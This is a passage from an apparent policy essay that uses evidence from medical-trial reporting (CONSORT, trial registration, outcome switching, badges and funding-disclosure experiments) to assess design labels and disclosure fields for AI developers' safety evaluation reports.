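Journals could ask their peer reviewers to do the checking. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tried this in two randomised trials. For half the manuscripts, they emailed the reviewers a list of ten important, often badly reported items and asked them to request anything missing. Across 243 published trial reports, authors covered 69.3% of the items with the email and 66.6% without it. Across 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The email may have slightly improved the trial reports, since the results are compatible with a gain of up to eight percentage points, but it clearly didn't solve the problem of incomplete reporting.

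Blanco and colleagues randomly divided 24 trial reports submitted to BMJ Open into two groups of 12. For one group, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked each report for eight core items and wrote specific requests for whatever was missing. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the reviewers' comments.

After revision, the checked papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for the papers' starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine checked papers that authors revised, six reached full marks. In the other group, only one paper had full marks, and it had them before revision.

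The trial was small and involved one checker at one journal. BMJ Open also rejected six of the papers after review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate the final scores of those papers. Leaving them out increases the difference to 1.75 items. The effect disappears only if the rejected papers in the checked group would not have improved and every paper in the other group would have reached full marks, which Blanco and colleagues consider highly unlikely.

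The specialist may have succeeded where the reminders failed because authors received precise requests while they still needed the editor's approval. Speich and colleagues instead relied on reviewers to notice and mention each gap. However, the two teams worked with different journals and manuscripts, and nobody has compared the methods directly.

Other experiments fit this explanation only partly. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a randomised trial of software that gave authors revising their papers a checklist suited to their study. Blanco and colleagues report that the software had no positive effect, but they also cite a trial in which a tool that helped authors during writing led to a moderate improvement without an outside checker. Hair and colleagues cite an improvement in reporting at ten Nature journals after they made a checklist compulsory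 at the first revision. This result comes from a comparison with other journals, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial.

The specialist spent an average of 87 minutes checking each paper, or about 11 minutes per item. At that speed, checking one AI benchmark against STREAM's 28 criteria would take about five hours. That is a long time for an unpaid reviewer, but not for a company releasing a leading AI model.

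### Concealment, blinding and funding

Leaving out whether the researchers assessed their results blind matters much more than leaving out the temperature of the animal house, because readers need to know about blinding to judge how far to trust the results. Hair and colleagues cite evidence that studies that don't report measures against bias tend to report larger effects. This is an association, and the omission itself may not be what inflates the results. A team that doesn't mention blinding may not have done it, or may have been careless in other ways.

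When a report leaves out a detail, the omission can be weak evidence of a problem with the study as well as with the report. For example, if an AI developer doesn't say whether its safeguards were active during a test, a reader has some reason to suspect the less favourable answer.

When a specialist checked manuscripts in Blanco and colleagues' trial, some of the largest gains were in the reporting of concealment and blinding. PLOS ONE's request, which nobody enforced, mostly produced better descriptions of the animals' living conditions, which are easy to add and rarely embarrassing. Hair and colleagues suggest concentrating on a smaller number of the most important items. For an AI report, these might include who ran the test, which safeguards were on and when the developer chose the pass mark.

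The CONSORT checklist also includes funding, because a sponsor may have money at stake in the result. But a checklist for published papers cannot reveal a trial that the sponsor never published. The editors of leading medical journals wrote in 2004 that results which threaten financial interests are especially likely to stay hidden.

The experiments on checklists also provide little evidence about commercial research. Companies sponsored only 12 of the 243 trial reports and 11 of the 178 protocols that Speich and colleagues analysed, and initiated two of the 24 trials in Blanco and colleagues' experiment. Academic authors may have no reason to refuse a request for missing details, but an AI developer reporting on its own product may have a commercial reason to leave them out.

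### The 2005 registration rule

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time they enrolled their first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. Drazen, Frizelle and colleagues (2005) explained in a follow-up that many ongoing trials had not been registered at the start.

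ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, which announced the rule, gives two main reasons for it. The first is that patients volunteer for trials partly to help others, so researchers owe them an honest report. The second is that doctors rarely change their practice because of a single trial. They look at many studies together, and will be misled if sponsors have hidden the unfavourable ones.

A registry had to be free to read, searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit organisation. Each entry had to include the hypothesis, the main and secondary outcomes, the planned number of participants, the funding source and the key dates. The editors knew of only one registry that qualified at the time, the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. They exempted early studies of major toxicity and of how drugs move through the body from registration.

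The editors expected sponsors to complain about delays and about competitors reading their plans. They answered that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. AI companies could raise the same objections to a public register of safety tests, although a company can now prove the date of a private plan by publishing a hash of it.

Journals that adopted the rule as their own got much better compliance than journals that merely endorsed it. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined 302 randomised trials that appeared in major clinical journals in November 2010:

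| Where the trial appeared | Reports that gave a registration number |
|---|---|
| Journals belonging to the ICMJE | 38 of 39 (97%) |
| Other journals that endorsed its requirements | 95 of 190 (50%) |
| Journals that did not endorse them | 33 of 73 (45%) |

Endorsement alone made a difference of only five percentage points. But enforcement can't explain the whole difference between 97% and 50%, because the ICMJE's members include the best-known journals in medicine, which can reject most submissions and whose authors may be better organised to begin with.

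### Registered late

Readers need to know whether researchers registered a trial before starting it, which a registration number alone doesn't show. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials in the ICMJE's five founding journals. Of these, 96% listed a registration number, but researchers had registered only 60% before starting. Some of the late ones may have begun before the ICMJE's registration rule took effect. A label saying only "registered" would have been accurate for nearly all of these trials, but it would not have shown which ones researchers had registered late.

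*When are clinical trials registered?* describes another sample, in which researchers had registered most trials late but before submitting the paper to the journal. Some may have treated registration as part of the paperwork for publication. Others may not have known about the rule or realised that it covered their study. Late registration lets researchers see the results before naming the main outcome. Support among researchers was low at first. In a 2007 survey, 21% said they had registered all their ongoing trials since 2005, and 47% said they would register future ones.

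Several countries, including the United States, now back the journals' rule with laws that require researchers to register trials and specify outcomes in advance, according to *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019).

None of these counts shows what would have happened without the rule. Journals introduced it for everyone at once, so no comparable group of trials was exempt, and legal and public pressure grew over the same years. The surveys of published papers also miss trials that nobody registered or published.

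### Switched outcomes in five leading journals

A registered plan only helps if someone compares it with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each trial, the team looked for the outcomes that the researchers had specified before starting, in a protocol if possible and otherwise in a registry, and checked whether the paper reported them. The team counted openly declared changes as correct.

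The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without identifying them as new. A reader of such a paper can't tell whether a favourable result was the planned test or one of several that the researchers examined afterwards.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals letters of correction about 58 of the trials (87%). A single undeclared secondary outcome was enough to require a letter, so that percentage may overstate how serious the problems were. Thirteen trials (19%) omitted at least one planned main outcome entirely.

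| Journal | Trials | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 19 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 7 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 3 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 0 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The journals with the most public protocols also had the best record on main outcomes, perhaps because authors are more careful when readers can see the original plan. But the numbers for two of the journals are very small, and the pattern may be partly due to the method. Where no protocol was available, the team relied on registry entries, which are often shorter and vaguer, so some apparent mismatches may reflect a poor entry.

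The New England Journal of Medicine had the best record on main outcomes, but it rejected every letter. Its editors said they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although the journal was listed as an endorser. They also said interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and registry themselves, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. JAMA's editors considered errors in registry entries mainly a problem for the people who run the registries.

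Editors at Annals of Internal Medicine objected more substantially. They argued that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong or poorly chosen, that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that the discrepancies they had reviewed did not change the interpretation of the trials. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, so their figures don't contradict the editors' claim about interpretation. But CONSORT already lets researchers change a poor outcome if they declare the change, and readers need to know about a change to judge it.

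Other research suggests that switching often favours the result researchers want. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, which found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of the studies also looked at the direction of the changes and found that they favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues held their own study to the standard they were applying. They added two outcomes after it had begun, one of which was the number of trials with a public protocol, and said so in the paper. They also published their working for every trial, which allowed critics to find two coding errors among 756 reported discrepancies.

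### What carries over to AI reports

Medical researchers mostly supplied the information that someone checked before publication. Nearly all authors in ICMJE journals provided registration numbers, but some had registered late. BMJ Open authors filled the gaps that a specialist pointed out. If AI reports had to carry a "pre-registered" label, developers would probably add it, but they could still have run the whole test before registering. The label would be more useful if it gave the dates of registration and the first test run, and if someone outside the company had checked both.

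The timing of the check also matters. The specialist at BMJ Open intervened while authors could still change their papers and wanted the journal to accept them. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to journals after the papers had appeared, and the journals published only 40% of their letters, with a median delay of 99 days. For an AI model, the equivalent time is before release, when the developer still needs something from the person checking.

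Some organisations already have that kind of influence over AI developers. ARC Prize can refuse to verify a score on its hidden games, and a large customer can refuse to buy a model whose evaluation report is incomplete. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's access to the European market, but it receives most of the relevant information privately. Any of them could use a short checklist, provided someone had the time and skill to check the answers against the test records.

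Some journals go further with Registered Reports. Before the results exist, they review a study's question and methods and agree to publish the paper, so the authors don't need a striking result to get published. An AI developer could offer similar assurance by agreeing in advance that an outside evaluator will publish its findings, whatever they are.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

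AI developers publish their own reports, such as system cards, so no editor can require them to add missing details like the number of hours the red team worked. Even medical journals, which had this power over researchers and had publicly supported the standards, often failed to use it. A voluntary AI standard with no gatekeeper would probably do worse.

Models also change much faster than medical treatments. A drug's chemical composition normally stays the same after a trial, so the result remains relevant for years. A developer may update a model or its safeguards within weeks of a test. The correction letters that journals published typically took 99 days to appear, and a developer might replace a model in that time. Checks before publication need not be slow, however. At BMJ Open, all authors who had to revise their papers met the journal's usual deadline, even with the specialist's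 extra requests. At PLOS ONE, where nobody checked the answers, requesting the checklist increased the median time in the editorial office from six days to nine, including any time spent waiting for authors.

The start of a medical trial is relatively easy to establish, because hospitals and ethics committees know about it and patients join on particular dates. But an AI company can run a test without anyone outside knowing, so an outsider would usually need access to the company's records to confirm that it registered the test before first running it.

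Medical trials also tend to have few main outcomes. The 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked averaged 1.4 each, while a system card may include dozens of tests with no indication of which ones the safety claim depends on. If each test took as long to check as one medical trial, a card with 40 tests would take 40 to 280 hours. A developer could make the job manageable by naming in advance the few results that would change its decision to release the model.

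The medical editors argued for registration partly because patients in trials accept a risk for the benefit of others. This argument applies poorly to AI, since most AI tests involve no such patients. Their other argument, that hidden results mislead readers, applies well. Hidden results can mislead readers about AI at least as badly as about drugs, because doctors can often compare several trials by different teams, while nearly all the AI results that Reuel and colleagues examined had no second measurement for comparison.

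## What happens when labels are voluntary and self-applied?

Neither the EU nor California requires AI developers to put design labels on their evaluations, so a developer can decide whether to use one and fill it in itself. Economic theory gives surprising reason for optimism about this arrangement. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) helped found a theory in which sellers who are free to stay silent end up telling buyers everything, as long as they can't lie.

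### Why silence should be bad news

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, which he may reveal, conceal or describe vaguely but may not misstate. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, the buyer should assume that anything the salesman conceals is very bad. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

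Suppose four companies each publish an evaluation, and the evaluations are scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 for quality based on how many good design features they have. Each company can truthfully disclose its score or omit it, and wants readers to think as highly of its work as possible. Readers know the four scores but not which company has which. A reader who knows nothing else about a silent company should assume its score is the average for all the companies that are still silent.

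| Companies still silent | Reader's estimate for a silent company | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Companies 3 and 4 disclose because their numbers are above the average of 2.5. This lowers the average among the companies that haven't disclosed, so company 2 discloses too. Only the worst company has no reason to disclose, and readers can work out its number because every other company has disclosed.

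The result depends on disclosure having no downside for the company. If disclosing is as bad for a company as losing 0.6 points, perhaps because of staff time or lost secrecy, company 2 would get 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent with company 1. It would therefore stay silent, and a reader who assumed the worst would underrate it.

The buyer also has to notice that something is missing. A buyer who has never heard of pre-registration won't wonder why a report doesn't mention it.

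### Readers are not sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player, the sender, saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to the other, the receiver, who had to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders could not lie. Receivers knew how likely each number was and that the sender had seen the real one, according to the researchers' article on the economics site VoxEU.

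In theory, every sender should have revealed the number unless it was the lowest possible. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they got no number. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers. Jin and colleagues found evidence that receivers had trouble both anticipating the senders' strategy and working out what silence implied. Receivers did better when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

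Readers of AI reports rarely get that kind of feedback, since they may never find out how good a test was. They also often don't know what the developer could have disclosed. For both reasons, they would probably be even less sceptical than the laboratory participants, although regulators and specialist journalists who read many reports may learn to notice omissions.

If four in five readers rate every silent company at 2.5, and the rest work out that only companies 1 and 2 are silent and rate them at 1.5, a silent company gets an average rating of 2.3. Company 2 is then better off saying nothing.

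A missing label is stronger evidence of a weak test when more developers with strong tests use the label. Suppose that half of all tests are strong, and that developers with weak tests never use the label. If only one in ten developers with a strong test uses it, a missing label raises the chance that the test is weak from 50% to just 53%. If nine in ten use it, the chance rises to 91%. A rarely used label therefore gives readers almost no reason to distrust reports without it. Once most strong tests carry the label, a developer that omits it should expect readers to ask why.

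### Do badges change what authors do?

A badge might also persuade authors to work differently. In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began offering badges to authors who put their data in an open repository. Authors applied once the journal had accepted their paper, and editors checked their evidence before printing the badge at the top of the article. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,478 articles from this journal and four others that did not offer badges.

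Before the badges, an average of 2.5% of the journal's articles reported open data. Afterwards the average was 22.8%, and it reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. The average in the other four journals fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. Kidwell and colleagues argue that the badges caused the rise, because the journal is unlikely to have suddenly attracted the few psychologists who already shared data. Some of them worked at the Center for Open Science, which created the badges.

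But the journal also introduced four other measures in 2014, any of which could have contributed, according to a criticism by Hilda Bastian relayed in *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*. At *Biostatistics*, which had offered badges since 2009, data sharing rose by only 7.6% and code sharing did not change.

Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett ran the first randomised trial of badges for data sharing (*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, 2020). They emailed authors whose papers were under review at BMJ Open, a medical journal. Every email described the journal's data-sharing policy, but only half offered a badge for sharing.

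| | No badge offered | Badge offered |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 54 | 57 |
| Shared data openly | 2 | 2 |
| Said data were available on request | 30 | 32 |

The odds of sharing were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 0.9, 95% interval 0.1 to 9.0). The interval is very wide because recruitment was slow. The team wanted 171 papers per group but randomised only 80, some of which it later excluded. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but a rise like the one at *Psychological Science* is not plausible for these authors, because about 13 of the 57 would have shared at that journal's average rate after badges. The authors had also volunteered for the trial, so they were probably more interested in sharing than most.

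Rowhani-Farid and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differed. Medical data are harder to share because patients have a right to confidentiality, and psychologists were already more used to the idea of open data. One of the researchers behind the 2016 study told them that badges may need a stronger signal from the journal. *Psychological Science* displayed its badges on articles, on its website and in weekly emails, while the BMJ Open authors received a single private offer.

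The trial compared individual authors within one journal, so it could not detect a change in what everyone at the journal expected of each other. The study of *Psychological Science* could, but it could not separate the badge's effect from those of the journal's other reforms. The trial is better evidence of how one author responds to the offer of a badge, and it suggests that an AI developer would not do expensive extra work for a small mark on its report. The developer might respond differently if buyers or competitors came to expect the mark, but neither study tested companies.

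### When the badge becomes the goal

Klonsky (2024) argues in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* that badges can make research worse. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more others will distort both the indicator and the activity it was meant to measure. Schools judged on test scores, for example, may neglect subjects the tests leave out.

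In Klonsky's account, this has already happened in psychology. Journals came to prefer papers that tested a hypothesis, so researchers began inventing hypotheses after seeing their results. Journals also preferred P values below 0.05, so researchers tried different analyses until they got one. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* favoured papers with several studies, and the average rose from 1.6 studies per paper in 1982 to 5.1 in 2016. When other researchers repeated studies from three leading journals, those from this journal had the lowest replication rate, at 23%. That figure is consistent with Klonsky's argument but doesn't prove it, because social psychology may be harder to replicate than other fields.

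He expects the same to happen with pre-registration badges. Researchers can earn a badge for planning one analysis when eight might be reasonable, and some will register a plan after looking at the data. Unfavourable studies will still go unpublished, so the badges will appear on favourable ones.

One of his examples comes from early in his own career, when he found a link between a bodily measure and a diagnostic questionnaire, using an analysis he had planned for months. The link vanished when he removed one extreme value. If he had registered the plan and run only the planned analysis, he could have published a false result with a badge. He accepts that a registered plan can include such checks, but he doubts that people chasing badges will write good plans.

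There is some evidence of misuse. Klonsky cites an early analysis of *Psychological Science* articles with pre-registration badges, in which 89% contained undisclosed changes to the plan, such as changes to the hypothesis, the variables or which participants to exclude. In a later analysis, most studies that had received badges or money for pre-registering had altered their hypotheses. Klonsky also claims that readers treat a badge as proof that a finding is true, but he bases this on remarks and tweets by colleagues.

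The 89% figure is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a badge, but it doesn't show that the badge caused the changes. In trials that carried no badge, medical researchers also switched outcomes without telling readers.

The 89% figure was also possible only because someone could compare the papers with their plans. According to Jamieson and colleagues, the Center for Open Science intends its pre-registration badge for studies that followed their registered protocol. If so, many of the 89% should not have received the badge as published, and a careful check before publication could have caught them.

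Checked badges for open data have a better record. Kidwell and colleagues looked at articles that claimed to have put their data on a website or in a repository, and tried to find the data:

| What they found | *Psychological Science*, with badge (46 articles) | *Psychological Science*, no badge, after badges began (18) | Other four journals (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data available | 100% | 78% | 41% |
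| Data matched the description | 91% | 72% | 27% |
| Data usable | 76% | 56% | 22% |
| Data complete | 83% | 39% | 16% |

A reader who saw the badge could be much more confident of finding the data. The editors' checks can't explain all of this, because authors with well-organised data were probably more likely to apply for a badge.

An open data badge does not ensure that an article's results can be reproduced. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 *Psychological Science* articles with these badges. Nine articles' numbers could be reproduced without the authors' help and another six with it, but ten could not be fully reproduced. The main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analysis.

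The data badge may have done better than the pre-registration badge because it is faster to check. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues needed an average of three minutes to confirm that a dataset was available and would open, though they did not check whether it was complete. Goldacre and colleagues found that comparing a medical trial with its registered plan can take hours, so an editor who has time to check a dataset will still be tempted to skip this comparison.

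### Who could check a label on an AI report?

Jamieson and colleagues recommend linking a signal to evidence that someone other than the signaller can easily verify. For an AI report, different people hold different parts of that evidence.

| Who checks | What they can confirm cheaply | What they would struggle to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Almost every entry, from its own records | Anything in a way that a distrustful reader would accept |
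| Outside evaluator | Its own hours, access and methods, and who wrote its questions | Whether the developer had already run similar tests; whether the questions were in the training data |
| Auditor with access to company records | The date of the first logged run; whether the report matches the plan | Tests that left no record; the full contents of the training data |
| Registry | The date of the plan, later edits to it, and how many plans the developer has filed | Whether testing began before the plan was filed; whether the report followed the plan |

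A registry costs the least to run of these because software can do most of the work. It suits the pre-registration label, and a report could link directly to the dated plan. But the registry contains only what the developer files, so a label based on its records should read "plan filed on 3 March" rather than "test planned in advance".

An evaluator can easily sign a statement about the access and time it had, because it knows facts such as whether it was given a version of the model without safeguards. If readers can see the signed original, the developer can't quietly exaggerate the evaluator's role. The evaluator's statement about its own independence is less reliable, but readers could check it against the contract if the terms are public.

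An auditor would need the company's records to confirm that no test run came before the plan, and an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level would not go deep enough. But the auditor does not need to check every label. If a developer publishes 20 labels and four are false, an auditor who picks five at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one false label. The developer has to expect some penalty if the auditor finds one, such as a published correction or the loss of the right to use the label.

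These checks could be combined. The developer would fill in the label, the registry would supply the date, the evaluator would sign the entries about its own work, and an auditor would examine a sample. The label should also list who checked each entry, because "held out" is weaker evidence when it comes from the developer than when it comes from an auditor who has seen the access records.

### What a "not done" field adds

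A badge tells readers only about the features an evaluation has. Suppose that outsiders tested a model with a registered plan, but the developer had seen the questions and kept the safeguards on throughout. A report with badges would show two badges, and few readers would think about the two that were missing. A fixed form would show four lines:

- Plan registered before testing: yes, with a link
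- Questions withheld from the developer: no
- Tested by an outside group: yes
- Safeguards off for at least part of the test: no

The form shows readers what a developer has omitted. Noticing omissions is the condition in Milgrom's theory that readers of AI reports are least likely to meet on their own. Fixed answers also limit vagueness. The salesman in Milgrom's model can say something true but uninformative, as a developer might by writing that it used "appropriate external testing". When the options are "yes" and "no", a developer can avoid a clear answer only by leaving an obvious blank.

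The field also makes hiding a weakness riskier for a developer. A developer can leave out a badge without lying, but one who answers "yes" when the truth is "no" makes a false statement that an auditor could expose.

BMJ Open already uses a version of this field. Every research article must include a data sharing statement, even if only to report that no data are available. In the badge trial, about 40% of the papers in each group reported no additional data. The requirement clearly didn't make most authors share, but readers of those papers at least knew not to expect more data.

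The form should allow answers other than "yes" and "no". Some testing is exploratory and some answers are sensitive, so it could include "not applicable" and "withheld", each with a reason. If no reason were required, a developer could use either answer to avoid an awkward "no".

A developer could still decline to use the form, which would leave readers no better off than they are with missing badges. The field is most useful when someone with influence over the developer, such as a large customer, can insist on a completed form.

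## Do design labels change how readers weigh scientific findings?

Doctors trust a well-designed drug trial more than a poorly designed one, at least when a short summary describes the design. A funding disclosure has a smaller and less certain effect. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) found that American doctors rated trials lower when a drug company had funded them, but later experiments in France and the Netherlands detected no such effect. An experiment on how psychology researchers respond to pre-registration was inconclusive.

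### How a vignette experiment works

These are all vignette experiments, in which readers judge descriptions that are identical except for details that the researchers vary at random. For example, some doctors read that a drug company paid for a trial, and others read the same summary without that line. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference in the groups' average ratings that is larger than chance would explain comes from that line. Comparing real papers could not show this, because company trials may also differ from public ones in size, topic and results.

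The method's weakness is that doctors rate how likely they would be to prescribe an invented drug with no patient to treat and nothing to lose by being wrong, so their ratings may not match their decisions in practice. In Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, the physician Jalees Rehman calls the situation in the Kesselheim experiment highly artificial. He writes that most doctors he works with would not change their practice because of a short abstract and would first want to read the full article and talk to colleagues.

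Readers may also give the answer they think they ought to give. The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some may have rated the company-funded trials lower because that seemed responsible.

A rise in average trust isn't necessarily an improvement, so researchers also have to vary the quality of the study design and check whether readers rate better designs as more trustworthy.

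### Can doctors recognise a strong trial?

Kesselheim and colleagues varied the quality of the trials they described. They approached 503 board-certified American internists (specialists in adult medicine), and 269 took part. Each read summaries of three trials, each of a different invented drug: lampytinib for high cholesterol, bondaglutaraz for diabetes and provasinab for angina. The researchers asked the doctors to assume that the regulator had approved the drugs, that insurance covered them, and that the trials had appeared in reputable journals.

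Each summary came in a high-, medium- or low-rigour version. Scientific American reproduces two of the versions for lampytinib:

| | High rigour | Low rigour |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Double-blind | None |
| Comparison | An existing drug, ezetimibe | Usual care |
| Length of treatment | 36 months | 4 months |
| Main outcome | Death from heart disease, heart attack or stroke | Change in cholesterol levels |
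| Patients | People with heart disease or at least three major risk factors for it | Men with inherited high cholesterol and no other medical problems |

The doctors then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how rigorous the study was, how confident they were in its conclusion, and how likely they were to prescribe the drug. The team reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher score were twice as high for one version as for the other.

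Ratings rose with the rigour of the design. The odds of a higher rigour score were nearly eight times as great for the high-rigour version as for the low-rigour one, and the odds of a higher confidence score were five to six times as great. Kesselheim and colleagues also compared willingness to prescribe for each of these versions with the medium one, and found odds ratios of 3.07 for high rigour (95% interval 2.18 to 4.32) and 0.64 for low rigour (0.46 to 0.89).

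The prescribing result reflects both what the trials found and how well they were run. A drug that prevents heart attacks is more useful to a patient than one only shown to lower cholesterol, so a doctor could reasonably prefer lampytinib after reading the high-rigour summary even if both trials had been equally careful. The scores for rigour are better evidence that the doctors recognised good methods.

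*How physicians interpret information about prescription drugs* describes a similar experiment that researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later ran with over 600 primary care doctors. The doctors read about a trial of an invented diabetes drug. The researchers randomly varied the trial's rigour (shown by details such as its size or length), the format (a journal abstract, or a sales leaflet with or without graphics) and the reading time (30 seconds or unlimited).

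Doctors who read the high-rigour version found the data more credible and important, saw less bias in the study, and felt less need for caution. But they didn't rate the drug's benefits significantly higher. Two experiments have therefore found an effect on how doctors judge a study, but it is less certain that their view of the drug changes too. The results for the drug may differ because Kesselheim's high-rigour trial measured a more valuable outcome.

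Neither team told the doctors that a trial was "high quality", so the doctors had to work this out from the description. They could do so because they knew, for example, why blinding matters. These results therefore support detailed reporting for specialists. They are much weaker evidence about how readers without that training would respond to the same details, or whether a grade summarising those details would help.

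Doctors given only 30 seconds to read the study rated its credibility, rigour and importance lower than doctors with unlimited time did. The format had no overall effect, but doctors with unlimited time rated the journal abstract as more credible than the sales leaflet, while those with 30 seconds did not distinguish between them. Labels are meant partly for people in a hurry, so an experiment in which everyone reads carefully may overstate how well a label in ordinary text would work.

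### Who paid for the trial?

Kesselheim and colleagues also varied the funding line at the end of each summary. A third of the versions had no such line, and a third named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, as the funder. The rest named a large drug company and said that the lead author consulted for it.

Compared with no funding line, the company disclosure lowered all three ratings:

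| Rating | Odds ratio, company funding against no disclosure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the trial | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Confidence in the results | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Willingness to prescribe | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

The odds of a higher prescribing score were about half as high for company trials as for NIH trials (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.37 to 0.71). This difference was similar at every level of rigour.

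To see what this means in practice, suppose that half of all doctors would be inclined to prescribe a drug after a medium-rigour trial with no funding line. Multiplying the published odds ratios gives approximate figures for the other versions:

| Design | Company funding | No funding line | NIH funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rigour | 68% | 75% | 80% |
| Medium rigour | 40% | 50% | 57% |
| Low rigour | 30% | 39% | 46% |

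A high-rigour company trial still does much better than a low-rigour NIH trial, so these doctors weren't simply dismissing company research. But a medium-rigour company trial does slightly worse than a low-rigour NIH trial. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the 50% starting point is invented. Still, the table shows that a funding disclosure can outweigh a moderate difference in design.

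The experiment can't separate the effect of the funding from the effect of the lead author's consulting work, because the two always appeared together. Rehman also points out that many NIH review panels fund only about the top 10% of proposals, so doctors may have treated the agency's name as a "badge of excellence" rather than a neutral fact.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tried to make the test more realistic in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*. They took 75 real abstracts of company-funded drug trials from 2010, all with conclusions in favour of the treatment, translated them into French, and disguised the drugs and authors. Each abstract had three versions: one with no disclosure, one that named the company funding the trial, and one that also listed which authors worked for the company or had other financial ties to it. The team asked 354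 French general practitioners to read one abstract each and rate their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. The doctors did not know that the team was comparing different versions.

Naming the funder changed average confidence by 0.2 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.0). Disclosing the authors' financial ties as well changed it by −0.4 points compared with no disclosure (−1.3 to 0.4). Neither result was statistically significant.

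*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports a Dutch experiment that randomly varied the disclosure of industry ties and the result of an invented trial. The researchers told participating psychiatrists only that the study was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. The trial tested an antipsychotic called vinquerine and had the same flaws in every version, including a four-week follow-up and no blinding. In the versions with a disclosure, a company paid for the trial and employed the second author as a consultant.

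The team analysed answers from 393 psychiatrists. Average credibility was 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference of 0.12 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.47). The trial's result mattered more. Average credibility was 5.10 when vinquerine did no better than an existing drug and had important side effects, and 4.29 when it did better and had few. The psychiatrists may have found the better result implausible given how weak the trial was.

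### Do the three funding experiments disagree?

The French and Dutch experiments did not detect an effect, but their intervals allow for one as large as Kesselheim's. The French team designed its trial to detect only a large effect, half of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). By a common conversion, Kesselheim's odds ratio of 0.71 for confidence corresponds to a drop of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Judging by the width of the published intervals, that would be roughly half a point on the French scale and 0.4 points on the Dutch one.

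The three results are therefore consistent with a small loss of trust or almost none. Even the interval for Kesselheim's confidence result nearly reaches 1, the value for no effect. A large effect on confidence now looks unlikely for doctors reading a single abstract.

Kesselheim's doctors may also have reacted more strongly because they knew what the study was about and could compare funding sources. The French and Dutch doctors did not know what their studies were about, and each read only one summary. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each American doctor's three summaries covered the full range of funding sources. A doctor who had just read an NIH trial would probably notice when the next one came from a drug company.

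If comparison does make the difference, a label would influence readers more on a page that showed several reports side by side than inside a single report. None of the three teams tested this directly, for instance by giving some doctors one summary and others three.

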